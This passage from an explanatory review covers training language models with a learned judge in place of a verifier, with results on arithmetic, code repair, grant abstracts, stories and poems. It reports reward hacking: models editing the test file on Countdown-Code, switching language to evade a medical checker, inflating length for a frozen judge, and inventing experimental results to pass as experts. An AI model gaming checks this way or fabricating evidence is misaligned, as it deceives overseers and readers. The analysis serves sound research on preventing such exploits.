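| Best alternative without a verifier | 40.7 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

RARO beat the best alternative without a verifier by 13.7 points on Countdown and, with the largest model, by 8.2 points on DeepMath. It scored lower than training with a verifier in every case. RARO closed about four fifths of the gap between the best alternative and training with a verifier on Countdown, and about half of it on DeepMath with the largest model. The smaller share on DeepMath makes sense if RARO is limited by how well the judge can check answers.

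The Countdown model also learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried combinations, noting that each was "too high" or "too low", and found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on the twentieth attempt. The search was clumsy and repeated several combinations, but the reference answers contained no such search to copy, and the fine-tuned model did not search.

RARO's benefit depended on how many tokens the model could use to reason. With a limit of 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of the puzzles, while the fine-tuned model solved 40.7% at every limit. The two were about equal at 512 tokens, and RARO reached 61.3% at 4,096. Much of the 13.7-point advantage therefore comes from teaching the model to use reasoning, which fine-tuning on bare answers does not do.

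Some direct evidence also suggests that the judge learned to recognize correct answers. Cai and colleagues had the trained generator attempt each DeepMath problem 16 times and ran a knockout tournament among the attempts, with the judge picking the winner of each match. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest one. Accuracy would not have changed if the judge had picked winners using only features unrelated to correctness.

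However, seeing the expert's answer gives this judge something close to an answer key on DeepMath. If the generator's final answer matches the expert's, the judge has little basis for choosing between them and will tend to declare a tie, which gives the generator a reward of 0.6. If the answers differ, the judge may identify the expert's, in which case the generator gets nothing. Matching the reference answer is therefore rewarded even when the judge can check little of the mathematics. The expert's answer is less useful as a key for tasks such as essay writing, where good answers can take many forms.

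Replacing the verifier also slowed training. Each step took 15% to 32% longer than with a verifier, and on Countdown, RARO needed more steps to reach similar accuracy because the judge had to learn what to reward before its rewards could improve the model.

### Three tasks with a hidden answer key

Bou and colleagues tested more cleanly whether the judge's score can replace a verifier. They used three tasks with a definite standard of correctness, trained the generator on the judge's score alone, and used the verifier only to measure the result.

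The first task was multiplication. The second was Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task on which Damani and colleagues had tested a flawed verifier. The model gets three or four numbers and a target, and must fill in a small Python file with an expression that reaches the target. It can also edit the file that contains the test, which would be cheating. In the third task, the model reads a molecule's structure in SMILES, a text notation chemists use, and works out its formula. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, and its formula is C2H6O. The notation usually leaves out hydrogen atoms, so the model has to infer how many there are.

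The table shows results on 800 new problems per task, with the judge's size in brackets.

| Training method | Multiplication (accuracy) | Countdown-Code (reward) | Formulas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 93.8% | 0.858 | 67.9% |
| Verifier and judge combined | 92.5% | 0.854 | 77.6% |
| Small judge alone | 86.1% (0.6B) | 0.718 (1.7B) | 77.3% (8B) |
| Large judge alone | 94.9% (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |
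| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5% | 0.449 | 94.5% |

(The Countdown-Code reward gives 0.2 for a readable but wrong answer, so a reward of 0.878 could mean that the model solved as few as 85% of the puzzles.)

With a large enough judge, the generator did as well as with a verifier on the first two tasks. The results don't show that it did better, because the confidence intervals overlap. The judge-trained models also had a longer training run, and the researchers reported the best result on the test problems from that run.

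The judge-trained model clearly beat the verifier-trained one on formulas. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because their verifier gave no partial credit. If all attempts at a problem are wrong, such a verifier gives them the same reward and the generator learns nothing. The judge may score a formula with one extra hydrogen higher than one that is wildly wrong. A verifier that gave partial credit might have helped just as much.

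But fine-tuning beat both of them on this task, scoring 12.9 points higher than the best judge. Converting the notation apparently takes little explicit reasoning, so a model can learn it directly from examples. A developer who wanted a formula converter would have no reason to train a judge.

The 0.5% for fine-tuning on multiplication needs the opposite correction. The fine-tuned models had to answer without reasoning, and few people could multiply four-digit numbers that way either. The comparison mostly shows the value of working through the steps, not that the judge taught the generator to multiply from nothing. Bou and colleagues mention that the generator started with lower accuracy on formulas than on the other tasks, so it could already do some multiplication, and the training may mainly have made it more reliable.

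The same 0.5% makes the smallest judge more impressive, though. It started from the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, learned from the same reference answers and also had to respond without reasoning, so it almost certainly could not have worked out the products itself. Yet it guided the generator to 86.1%. As Swamy and colleagues argued, recognizing a good answer can be much easier than producing one. For example, a judge can rule out many wrong answers to 2,314 × 4,027 by checking that the number has seven digits and ends in 8. Nobody has shown that the judge used these checks, but as training went on, higher scores did go with smaller errors, especially for the larger judges.

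These results are the strongest evidence so far that a reward for passing as an expert can teach substance, because the generator learned to give right answers from a judge that had no answer key. But the tasks were favorable, since the answer to a multiplication problem has no tone or vocabulary and only one number is correct. That leaves a judge almost nothing except correctness to learn from, and even crude checks of the answer's length and last digit test whether it is right. The tasks have so few surface features that they barely test whether the generator would learn more than how to imitate them.

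Countdown-Code puzzles can have several solutions, and the generator may favor different ones from GPT-5.5, which wrote the reference answers. Perhaps for this reason, the judge could still tell the two sources apart at the end of training. The generator became more accurate anyway, so a lasting surface difference doesn't necessarily stop correctness from improving.

The judge's instructions also included hints on multiplication and Countdown-Code. On multiplication, they described a reference answer as the "exact-product reference". On Countdown-Code, they listed the rules for a valid solution and stated whether the generator had changed the test file. A program had checked every reference solution, and none changed the test file, so cheating was easy to spot. The judge still had to learn to apply the rules, but it did not have to discover them from examples. On formulas, the instructions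 gave only the question and the proposed answer, so that result depends less on hints.

### How capable the judge must be

On Countdown-Code, smaller judges stopped helping after a while, and sometimes the generator got worse. The generator had 1.7 billion parameters throughout, so the difference between 0.718 and 0.878 came from the judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge brought the generator close to the verifier's result, and the 32-billion-parameter judge brought it past that result after 4,000 steps. On multiplication, a larger judge mainly saved time, at least above the smallest size. With judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the generator had nearly matched the verifier's result after 2,000 steps and caught up by 3,000.

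Damani and colleagues saw hardly any improvement on Countdown-Code from a judge's score alone, perhaps partly because their judge was no larger than their generator. The two studies also used different generators, reference answers and judge inputs, which may also explain the result.

Ye and colleagues found no such benefit. Giving their 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter judge lowered the student's rating from 48.9 to 47.8, and doubling the judge's size for the 7-billion-parameter student made almost no difference. They conclude that the student and the judge should be evenly matched.

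The two findings are compatible if a more capable judge helps only when a weaker one would miss what matters. Checking an arithmetic expression is hard for a small model, so a larger judge gives a more accurate reward. In ordinary conversation, even a small judge can find many differences between the student's answers and GPT-5-Chat's. A larger one may identify the student's answers with more confidence without being any better at ranking them. Bou and colleagues also guarded against overconfident judges by allowing training to skip the judge's updates when it was winning too easily.

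A large judge takes a lot of compute to train. The best one for Countdown-Code had about 19 times as many parameters as the generator it trained. But developers can discard the judge once the generator is trained.

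## Choosing what the judge sees and testing correctness separately

There is little point in training a large judge to recognize correct answers when a set of unit tests can do it in seconds. Damani and colleagues leave correctness to the verifier and use the judge only for what the verifier can't measure. They call the method VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer is

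$$R = V \times D,$$

where $V$ is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the judge's probability that it is a reference answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

### Multiplying or adding

A developer could also add the two scores. Suppose the judge gives 0.8 to answers that look human and 0.2 to answers that don't.

| Answer | Multiplied reward | Added reward |
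|---|---|---|
| Right, looks human | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Right, doesn't look human | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, looks human | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, doesn't look human | 0 | 0.2 |

Both versions rank every right answer above every wrong one, but they treat wrong answers differently. With addition, making a wrong answer look human adds 0.6 to the reward, so on a problem the generator can't solve yet, it learns to write more convincing wrong answers. With multiplication, all its attempts at that problem get zero reward, so it learns nothing from them.

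*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a training run that went wrong in this way. The reward added points for desirable behavior to points for correct answers, and at step 1,302 the total was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide recommends awarding points for behavior only when the answer is correct.

If the first score is a grade rather than a pass or fail, multiplying the scores still works, but a strict cut-off may not. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared the two methods in training that rewarded both quality and brevity. Multiplication kept quality up while shortening answers by a controlled amount. Rewarding brevity only above a certain grade did worse and made answers too short.

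Multiplication makes it hard to learn from difficult problems. VARL's generator makes eight attempts at each problem. All eight fail about 17% of the time if each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, and 85% of the time if each has a 2% chance. So the generator needs to succeed sometimes before VARL can teach it much.

The judge's score also has to be positive. Some adversarial methods use the log-odds, $\log(D/(1-D))$, which is about −1.4 for a right answer with a $D$ of 0.2. A wrong answer would earn zero, so the generator would earn more by getting the problem wrong. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using the plain probability, $D$.

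They also train the judge only on generated answers that passed the verifier, so that it learns to look for differences other than correctness. The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the average $D$ of those answers. The best possible judge gives an average $D$ of at most 1/2, so a generator that passes 65% of the time can get an average reward of at most 0.325, and it can raise that limit only by passing more often.

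Multiplying a correctness score by a second score doesn't stop a generator from exploiting the second score when its answers are right. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) multiplied a correctness score for medical answers by a score from a checker that looked for contradictions with the evidence. In one set-up, the model gave 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, although all its training data were in English. The Chinese answers scored about as well for correctness as the English ones, and the English-language checker was less likely to find contradictions in them.

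### Small repairs and better stories

Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on Python programs from coding competitions. They had 22,000 faulty programs for training, each with a human repair, and 500 for testing. The generator read the problem and the faulty program, reasoned about the fault and wrote a corrected program. The judge read everything except the reasoning.

VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same level as training on unit tests alone achieved. Its edits closely matched the human repairs in size, while the model trained only on tests made very large edits despite instructions not to rewrite everything. Training with the judge alone led to small edits but did not improve accuracy.

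One of the faulty programs stores the result of Python's sort command as its list. That command sorts a list in place and returns nothing, so the program ends up with no list. It also uses `^` for powers, which Python writes as `**`. The fine-tuned model fixed the powers but missed the sorting error. The model trained only on tests wrote a new, shorter program, which was also wrong. VARL's model fixed both errors and left the rest of the program unchanged.

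A developer who wanted only small edits could penalize large ones directly. The judge is more useful when nobody can write a formula for what they want, as with fiction. In the second experiment, the generator wrote stories from prompts that Reddit users had posted, and the reference answers were popular stories by other users.

Stories have no verifier in the usual sense, so Damani and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A generated story passed if Gemini ranked it above the human story for the same prompt. $V$ therefore measures one model's preferences, which a generator can learn to exploit, so they tested the trained models with a stronger evaluator, GPT-5.5, and different instructions.

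VARL's stories won 22% of these comparisons, up from 2% before. Training on Gemini's verdicts alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but it also produced the many ominous stories described earlier. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. GPT-5.5 also labeled stories by 15 traits, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. By these labels, VARL's stories were more varied than those produced by training on verdicts alone, and their mix of traits was closer to that of human stories.

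Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate because the stories lost coherence and became repetitive. In one, the hero's heart swells with joy three times. VARL avoided these problems, but GPT-5.5 still chose the human story almost four times out of five.

### A test that the model could edit

The third experiment used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles in which the model can also edit the file that tests its answer. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with a copy of the test that the model could not edit.

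VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly the level reached by training on the protected test. The model cheated on 1% of puzzles. A model that was instead fine-tuned on the reference answers and then trained on the editable test cheated on more than 96%.

A KL penalty did not prevent this at any of the three strengths they tried, including zero, probably because the penalty was too small relative to the gain from cheating. Suppose the fine-tuned starting model cheats once in 100 attempts. A model that always cheats, and otherwise writes as before, has a divergence from it of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. At the strongest setting, a $\beta$ of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046, while cheating can raise the average reward from 0.2 to 1. The penalty is small because the starting model already cheated sometimes, and only had to do so more often.

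The judge had a much stronger effect. Cheating began to rise around step 30 of VARL's training, then quickly fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the judge learned to treat it as a sign of generated answers. The reward for cheating then fell, even though cheating still passed the test.

Adding the two scores worked much less well. To see how that can happen, suppose the generator can solve 20% of the puzzles honestly, and the judge gives 0.5 to any honest attempt and 0.02 to any answer with an altered test.

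| | Average reward for honest attempts | Reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Added | 0.70 | 1.02 |

With addition, cheating earns more reward until the generator can solve more than 52% of the puzzles honestly. With multiplication, that threshold is 4%. In bug fixing, where cheating was not a problem, Damani and colleagues found little difference between adding and multiplying.

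The reference answers came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in 10% of them. A generator that matched them perfectly would also have cheated 10% of the time. If it cheated in only 1% of its passing answers, the best possible judge would give each cheating answer a reward of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91, and each honest answer only 0.48. So VARL's model cheated less than the theory predicts. Replay may be part of the reason. Half of the judge's generated examples were a random sample of all the passing answers so far, including those from the burst of cheating, so the judge may have kept penalizing cheating after it became rare. Rare cheating also gives the generator few chances to learn that cheating earns a higher reward.

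The 96% figure depends on a model that was unusually prone to cheating. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced the task in *Countdown-Code*. They trained eight models directly on the editable test, and only two learned to cheat. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that Damani and colleagues used. Bou and colleagues saw little tampering by their generator, which had not been trained on any examples of cheating.

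But a few such examples can be enough. Khalifa and colleagues took the six models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 of o4-mini's solutions. Only 1.2% of these solutions were cheats. The researchers had not planted them, but had kept every solution that passed the test, including those that passed by cheating. After further training on the editable test, one of the six models cheated on 96% of puzzles. A developer who filters training data with a flawed verifier could easily create the same problem.

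The cheating in these experiments is also easy to notice. Models rewrote the test or changed the target number in the puzzle to one they could reach. A judge might miss a subtler trick, such as a program that works only for the cases in the tests. Damani and colleagues say their results don't guarantee protection from reward hacking, and that the judge helps when the reference answers show the right behavior.

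### Giving the judge a summary

The story experiment also worked better when the judge did not read whole stories. When it did, it relied heavily on their length. The generator's stories swung between long and short, training was less stable, and fewer stories passed.

Damani and colleagues therefore had Gemini describe each story under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. Each part was at most three sentences long. The judge read only these descriptions. Training became steadier, and more stories passed.

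The generator then has to match the experts only in what the description records, because the judge sees nothing else. This is useful if the description leaves out distractions and keeps what matters. But the description also leaves out most of the wording, so a detector that reads the full text might still easily tell the generator's stories from the experts'.

Gemini's descriptions also mixed facts with its own opinion of the story's quality, because its instructions asked about plot holes, clichés and emotional impact. Some of the improvement may have come from the judge seeing those opinions. The descriptions covered tone, originality and coherence too, which are among the 15 traits that GPT-5.5 labeled in the evaluation, so a closer match on those traits partly reflects what the researchers chose to show the judge.

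### A judge with 44 weights

PARED, a method from Wiliński and colleagues, limits the judge's view much further and has no verifier. The developer chooses a short list of features, and the judge sees only their values. The experiments used eight features: scores from another language model for helpfulness and harmlessness, five numbers describing the mix of topics, and length.

The judge is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features, their squares and their pairwise products and converts it into a probability. Eight features give 44 weights, few enough for a person to read. Once the generator's outputs match the experts' on the averages of those 44 quantities, the judge can't distinguish the two, so it can't make the generator imitate anything else.

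GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 reference answers to questions from adults and children. Each audience had a separate judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained models' responses with those of the original models. The table shows the share of comparisons that each trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 (3B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
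| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | 75.9% |

PARED improved both fine-tuned models. Rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly made the fine-tuned Qwen model worse, but on Gemma it did much better than PARED. A judge that learns how to weigh the features is therefore not always worth the extra work.

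It is also unclear whether imitation produced the gains. Wiliński and colleagues measured how far the models' responses were from GPT-5.1's on the eight features. When they applied PARED after fine-tuning, the distance grew in all three experiments, even as the win rate rose. Two of the features measure quality, so PARED may have improved the responses without making them more like the reference answers. The "experts" were also not human, and the result rests on a single language model's preferences.

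PARED's best evidence concerns length. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the judge, the average response from the fine-tuned Qwen model grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while GPT-5.1's averaged 532. They found a cause in the judge's weights, which gave longer responses a higher score for both audiences. By the end of training, the judge rated the model's responses as more expert-like than the expert's in over 90% of pairs. When they kept retraining the judge, the model's responses averaged 648 tokens.

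Removing length from the list of features worked almost as well. The fine-tuned model reached a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen judge and 84.6% with a retrained one, compared with 58.1% and 85.8% when length was included. So a developer can sometimes use a frozen judge safely by hiding the feature that the generator would exploit. But the developer has to know which feature that is, and a judge with billions of parameters has no short list of weights to check.

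### Why one judge taught arithmetic and another did not

On Countdown-Code, Damani and colleagues' judge hardly improved accuracy without the verifier, while Bou and colleagues' judges worked well enough to make the verifier unnecessary. Based on their bug-fixing results, Damani and colleagues suggest that the style of an edit is easier to imitate than its correctness. The same may be true of the puzzles, but that wouldn't explain why Bou and colleagues' later study succeeded on them. Cai and colleagues also succeeded on similar puzzles, so their study offers a third case for comparison.

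| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
| Judge | 3B | 1.7B to 32B | 1.5B |
| Judge reasons before its verdict | No | No | Yes |
| What the judge reads | Both program files | The expression, and whether the test changed | The expert's and the generator's answers |
| Reference answers that cheat | 10% | None | None (no test to edit) |

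The size of the judge can't be the main reason Damani and colleagues' generator barely improved. Bou and colleagues' smallest judge had fewer parameters than Damani and colleagues' judge, and its generator still solved at least about 65% of the puzzles. Cai and colleagues' judge was even smaller. A larger judge does explain how Bou and colleagues caught up with the verifier.

The flawed reference answers probably did little harm either. Suppose the generator solves 20% of the puzzles and never cheats, and the judge checks only the arithmetic. Then 90% of the reference answers would be right, compared with 20% of the generated ones. The best judge would score right answers 0.82 and wrong ones 0.11, a clear signal. The judge alone also failed to improve accuracy in bug fixing, where the reference answers were human repairs.

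The starting model may have mattered more. Bou and colleagues' generator came from a newer family that already reasons at length, and it could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, compared with 2,048 for Damani and colleagues' generator, Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-3B's readiness to cheat is not the problem, since it rarely cheated when it trained on the judge's score alone. The differences in model family and token limit can't be the whole explanation, because Cai and colleagues also used an older Qwen2.5 model with a 2,048-token limit, though their puzzles may have been easier because the target was always 24.

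The largest difference is the length of training. Damani and colleagues made one pass through 15,000 puzzles, 128 at a time, or about 117 steps. Bou and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps, and their largest judge needed about 4,000 to overtake the verifier. The generators had the same learning rate, so Damani and colleagues' generator had far less opportunity to change. VARL tripled accuracy in about 117 steps, but it had a verifier from the first step, whereas a judge has to learn what a right answer looks like before it can reward one.

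What the judge reads may matter as much. Bou and colleagues gave their judge only the expression and the hints described earlier. Damani and colleagues' judge had to find the expression in two program files that are mostly the same in every honest answer. Cai and colleagues' judge could compare the answer with an expert's and reason before deciding. Without that reasoning, their method did no better on harder mathematics than fine-tuning.

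The most likely reasons are therefore short training and a judge with too little help, but these studies differ in too many ways to separate their effects. Researchers could test this directly by training Damani and colleagues' generator on the judge's score alone for several thousand steps, once with the judge reading both files and once with it reading only the expression.

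## Expert writing that has no answer key

After using a judge to train a model in arithmetic, researchers can check its answers. For a grant abstract or a poem, they have to ask readers which text they think the expert wrote or which one they prefer, and neither answer shows whether the work is sound.

### Grant abstracts written from a title

Bou and colleagues used large models for the grant abstracts because larger judges had given better results on their earlier tasks. The generator was Qwen3-32B, and the judge was Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the same family. The generator wrote 1,024 abstracts at each step, so it had written more than two million by about step 2,100, where the published examples come from.

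The researchers kept 128 titles out of training for the test. For each title, evaluators had to pick the generated abstract from a pair. The evaluators were five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and human readers who all had or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field. Three commercial models released in the summer of 2026 also wrote abstracts for comparison.

| Writer | Fooling rate, humans | Fooling rate, AI evaluators |
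|---|---|---|
| Generator after training | 55% | 35% |
| Generator before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the same abstracts | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human result is weaker than it looks. The 55% has a margin of error of 9 points, so it is consistent with guessing, but it is only 11 points above the figure for the untrained generator. If that figure has a similar margin, the difference has a margin of about 13 points, so training may not have made the abstracts any harder for people to spot.

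The AI evaluators give much clearer evidence that training had an effect. None of them had been the judge, so the generator had not merely learned to exploit one model's weaknesses. They still picked out the generated abstract 65% of the time on average. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a bound under which that success rate requires a total variation distance of at least 0.16 between generated and real abstracts.

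People identified Gemini's abstracts as machine-written 79% of the time, so they can do this task to some extent. But the untrained generator fooled them in 44% of comparisons, while it fooled the AI evaluators in at most 4%. Its abstracts therefore contained clear signs of machine writing that people often missed. If a generator fools people about 50% of the time, that doesn't show that its abstracts are free of such signs.

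The fooling rate seems to be a poor measure of scientific quality. People spotted abstracts by the commercial models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 more easily than those by a model with 32 billion parameters, even though the commercial models are far more capable. Their assistant style may be more recognizable. They also had no training on this task, so their low fooling rates are weak evidence about whether adversarial training is a good method.

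The fairer comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, which started from the same model and used the same 20,000 abstracts. The fine-tuned model fooled the AI evaluators only 4% of the time. But it wrote its abstracts without reasoning first, while the judge-trained model could reason for up to 1,536 tokens, which may explain some of the gap.

Training was also unstable. The fooling rate passed that of every alternative within 500 steps but then repeatedly dropped and recovered, so the 35% figure depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

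### Good arguments from invented evidence

Bou and colleagues also read some of the abstracts to see what had changed. Later abstracts had hypotheses based on preliminary findings, aims that would test those hypotheses, and experiments to address alternative explanations. The generator's reasoning, which the judge never saw, changed similarly, from generic and tentative remarks to an argument about what the findings implied and how far the project could go.

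These changes are the best sign in the experiment that the generator learned more than tone, but the evidence is informal. The researchers did not count these features or have blind readers score them, and the two abstracts they print in full were among the most successful at fooling evaluators.

The kidney abstract is a good example of the improved form because each step gives a reason for the next. The applicants argue that single antioxidants have failed in clinical trials, perhaps because kidney injury involves several kinds of harmful molecule at once. A mixture might do better, but the body handles mixtures of separate drugs poorly. They have therefore packed several antioxidants into one nanomedicine, which worked in mice, and now want to direct it to cell membranes, where many of the harmful molecules arise. Their first aim is to build this version, and their second is to test it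 against kidney injury.

The second example is about stem cells in aging bone marrow. Its title describes a search for transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) that could restore the old cells. The real applicants plan to look for candidates by sequencing RNA from the cells of mice of different ages. In the generated abstract, a new screening method has already identified a factor called Zfp335 that young stem cells need, and preliminary data indicate that it is defective in old ones. The applicants in this version plan to find out which genes Zfp335 controls, test whether it rejuvenates old cells, and screen for drugs.

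If that finding were real, the invented project would be further along than the real one. (Some details may echo older papers or proposals in the data that the model first learned from. In that case the discovery would belong to somebody else.)

An argument can be well constructed and still start from a false premise. A careful reader can tell from the abstract alone whether an aim would test the hypothesis, so the judge could learn to reward aims that do. But the judge had no way to check whether Zfp335 is defective in old stem cells, because that requires evidence from the cells themselves.

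Training a generator to pass as a human expert would reward it for inventing results. Suppose that 60% of real abstracts report preliminary results, and that the generator, which has none, reports them 10% of the time. An ideal judge that looks only at this feature gives abstracts that report results a probability of being real of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or 0.86, and gives those that don't 0.40/(0.40 + 0.90), or 0.31. The generator therefore gains 0.55 by making up a mouse experiment. If it admitted that it had no data, it would be easy to identify as a machine.

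The problem is partly due to the task. The prompt asked for a "scientifically plausible" abstract but supplied no results, so the generator could not have reported real ones. Bou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest giving the project's actual results to both the generator and the judge. Unsupported claims would then lower the generator's score instead of raising it. If 2% of real abstracts and 50% of generated ones made claims missing from the results, an ideal judge would give such abstracts only a 0.02/(0.02 + 0.50), or about 0.04, probability of being real. Checking an abstract against a record is also much easier than knowing what happens in mice, although the judge would still have to trust that the record is accurate.

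### Finding the subject from the score alone

In the biomedical-abstract experiment, Bou and colleagues got much better results with a co-trained judge than with the fixed one, which had left the generator writing about oysters. The experiment tested whether a judge can convey what to write about. The generator, Qwen3-8B, received no title or field, and the instructions to the co-trained judge, Qwen3-14B, did not mention the field either. The judge had to learn the field from the reference abstracts, and the generator had to learn it from the judge's scores.

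By the end of 2,000 steps, nearly all the generated abstracts were clearly biomedical. The researchers also measured how far apart the abstracts were in meaning. This variety fell at first and then returned to about its starting level. (Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed judge, also did the sorting by field. With instructions that spelled out what counts as biomedical, it no longer accepted the oysters, so it had evidently been able to recognize the problem.)

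Because a subject is content, the generator learned more than phrasing from this judge. But a paper's field is one of the easiest kinds of content to recognize, since a few technical terms identify it. The researchers also measured variety against the generator's own starting point, not against the real abstracts, so the generator could cover medical topics in quite different proportions from the literature and still score well. They did not evaluate whether the studies made sense.

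### Poems that GPT-5 liked

After testing RARO on mathematics, Cai and colleagues tested it on poetry, where no verifier exists. Their reference answers were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, a large online archive, and GPT-5 wrote a short request for each. One request was for a poem about a child's fragmented memory of a father leaving.

The researchers then tested the models on 256 requests kept out of training. GPT-5 compared each generated poem with a published one and chose the better of the two. The table shows how often it chose the generated poem, by model size.

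| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative method | 2.3% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 7.8% | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| RARO, best of 16 poems as chosen by its judge | 8.2% | 21.9% | 25.0% |

The largest model's gain of 19.1 points means 64 wins instead of 15. That is a real improvement by GPT-5's standards, but the published poem still usually won, as the human stories did in the work of Damani and colleagues.

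No human readers took part, and GPT-5's standards may differ from those of people who read poetry. GPT-5 also wrote the requests and was instructed to consider how well each poem fitted the request. A poem written in response to a request can follow it more literally than the poem that inspired the request.

The bottom row of the table suggests that the judge's choice among poems had little to do with GPT-5's preferences. In mathematics, letting the trained judge choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy by more than ten points for every model size. In poetry, the same procedure made little difference, and for the largest model it made none. The judge may have learned what made a poem look published, which may not be what made it good.

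Cai and colleagues had trouble finding out what the judge rewarded. It wrote reasons for its verdicts, but they could not extract a stable set of criteria from those reasons, and the judge could choose very different answers at different points in training. Rewards also swung throughout the poetry training, which had not happened in mathematics. It is hard to say whether such swings are a fault or the result of several styles of poem being equally good.

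### Passages in a famous author's style

The best evidence about people's opinions of literary writing comes from an experiment that trained models without a judge. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

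In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from these instructions alone. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers with no special training then compared the passages without knowing their origin. The writers never judged their own passages. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's passage over the human one.

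| | Prompted: closer to the author's style | Prompted: better written | Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper reports the 74% as an odds ratio of 8.16, which sounds more dramatic because it divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage (about 2.9 to 1) by the odds of choosing the human one (about 1 to 2.9). The table's percentages for prompted models are converted from such ratios. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal among 28 experts, some of whom said afterward that it had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

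Fine-tuning also helped the passages evade AI detectors. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero.

Supervised fine-tuning succeeded here, though it had hardly fooled anyone with grant abstracts. The tests differ, because picking the machine's text from a pair is easier than classifying a text on its own. The writing tasks differ too. Each copy of GPT-4o imitated one author, while the grant model learned from thousands of applicants. GPT-4o also did not have to decide what happens in the passage, because its instructions were based on a real passage by the author. The grant model had to devise a whole research plan from a title, without reasoning first. Fine-tuning seems to work well when someone else supplies the content.

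In fiction, though, surface and substance are hard to separate. A novelist can change the sentences without changing the plot, but the sentences are much of what makes the novel good. Readers who prefer a fine-tuned passage may be responding to real quality, such as fewer clichés. Also, an invented event in a novel is not a false claim, whereas an invented mouse experiment is.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The human passages were also imitations, so readers never chose between a model and the author it imitated. The writers earned $75 each for these imitations. The study used only 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one for each author. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a model could keep a whole book coherent.

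The two groups of readers disagreed most about the prompted passages. General readers found them slightly better written than the human ones, while trained readers chose them about a quarter of the time. Someone who tested only general readers would have concluded that prompting was enough to match the human passages.

### The imitators of 2023

An earlier study found that untrained readers can badly misjudge imitation when facts are at stake. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such copies, with up to 13 billion parameters, and had about 70 crowd workers compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's. The workers rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

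Tests with known answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after it trained on ChatGPT's conversations, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. But the training did teach the model to match ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, and the trained model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of the model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% after training.

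In one example, both models explain the difference between two methods of reinforcement learning, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, and everything in the copy's answer is wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that people without expertise or much time are easily misled by a confident, well-organized answer. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, which is a reason for caution about every result based on a language model's preferences, including the one about the poems.

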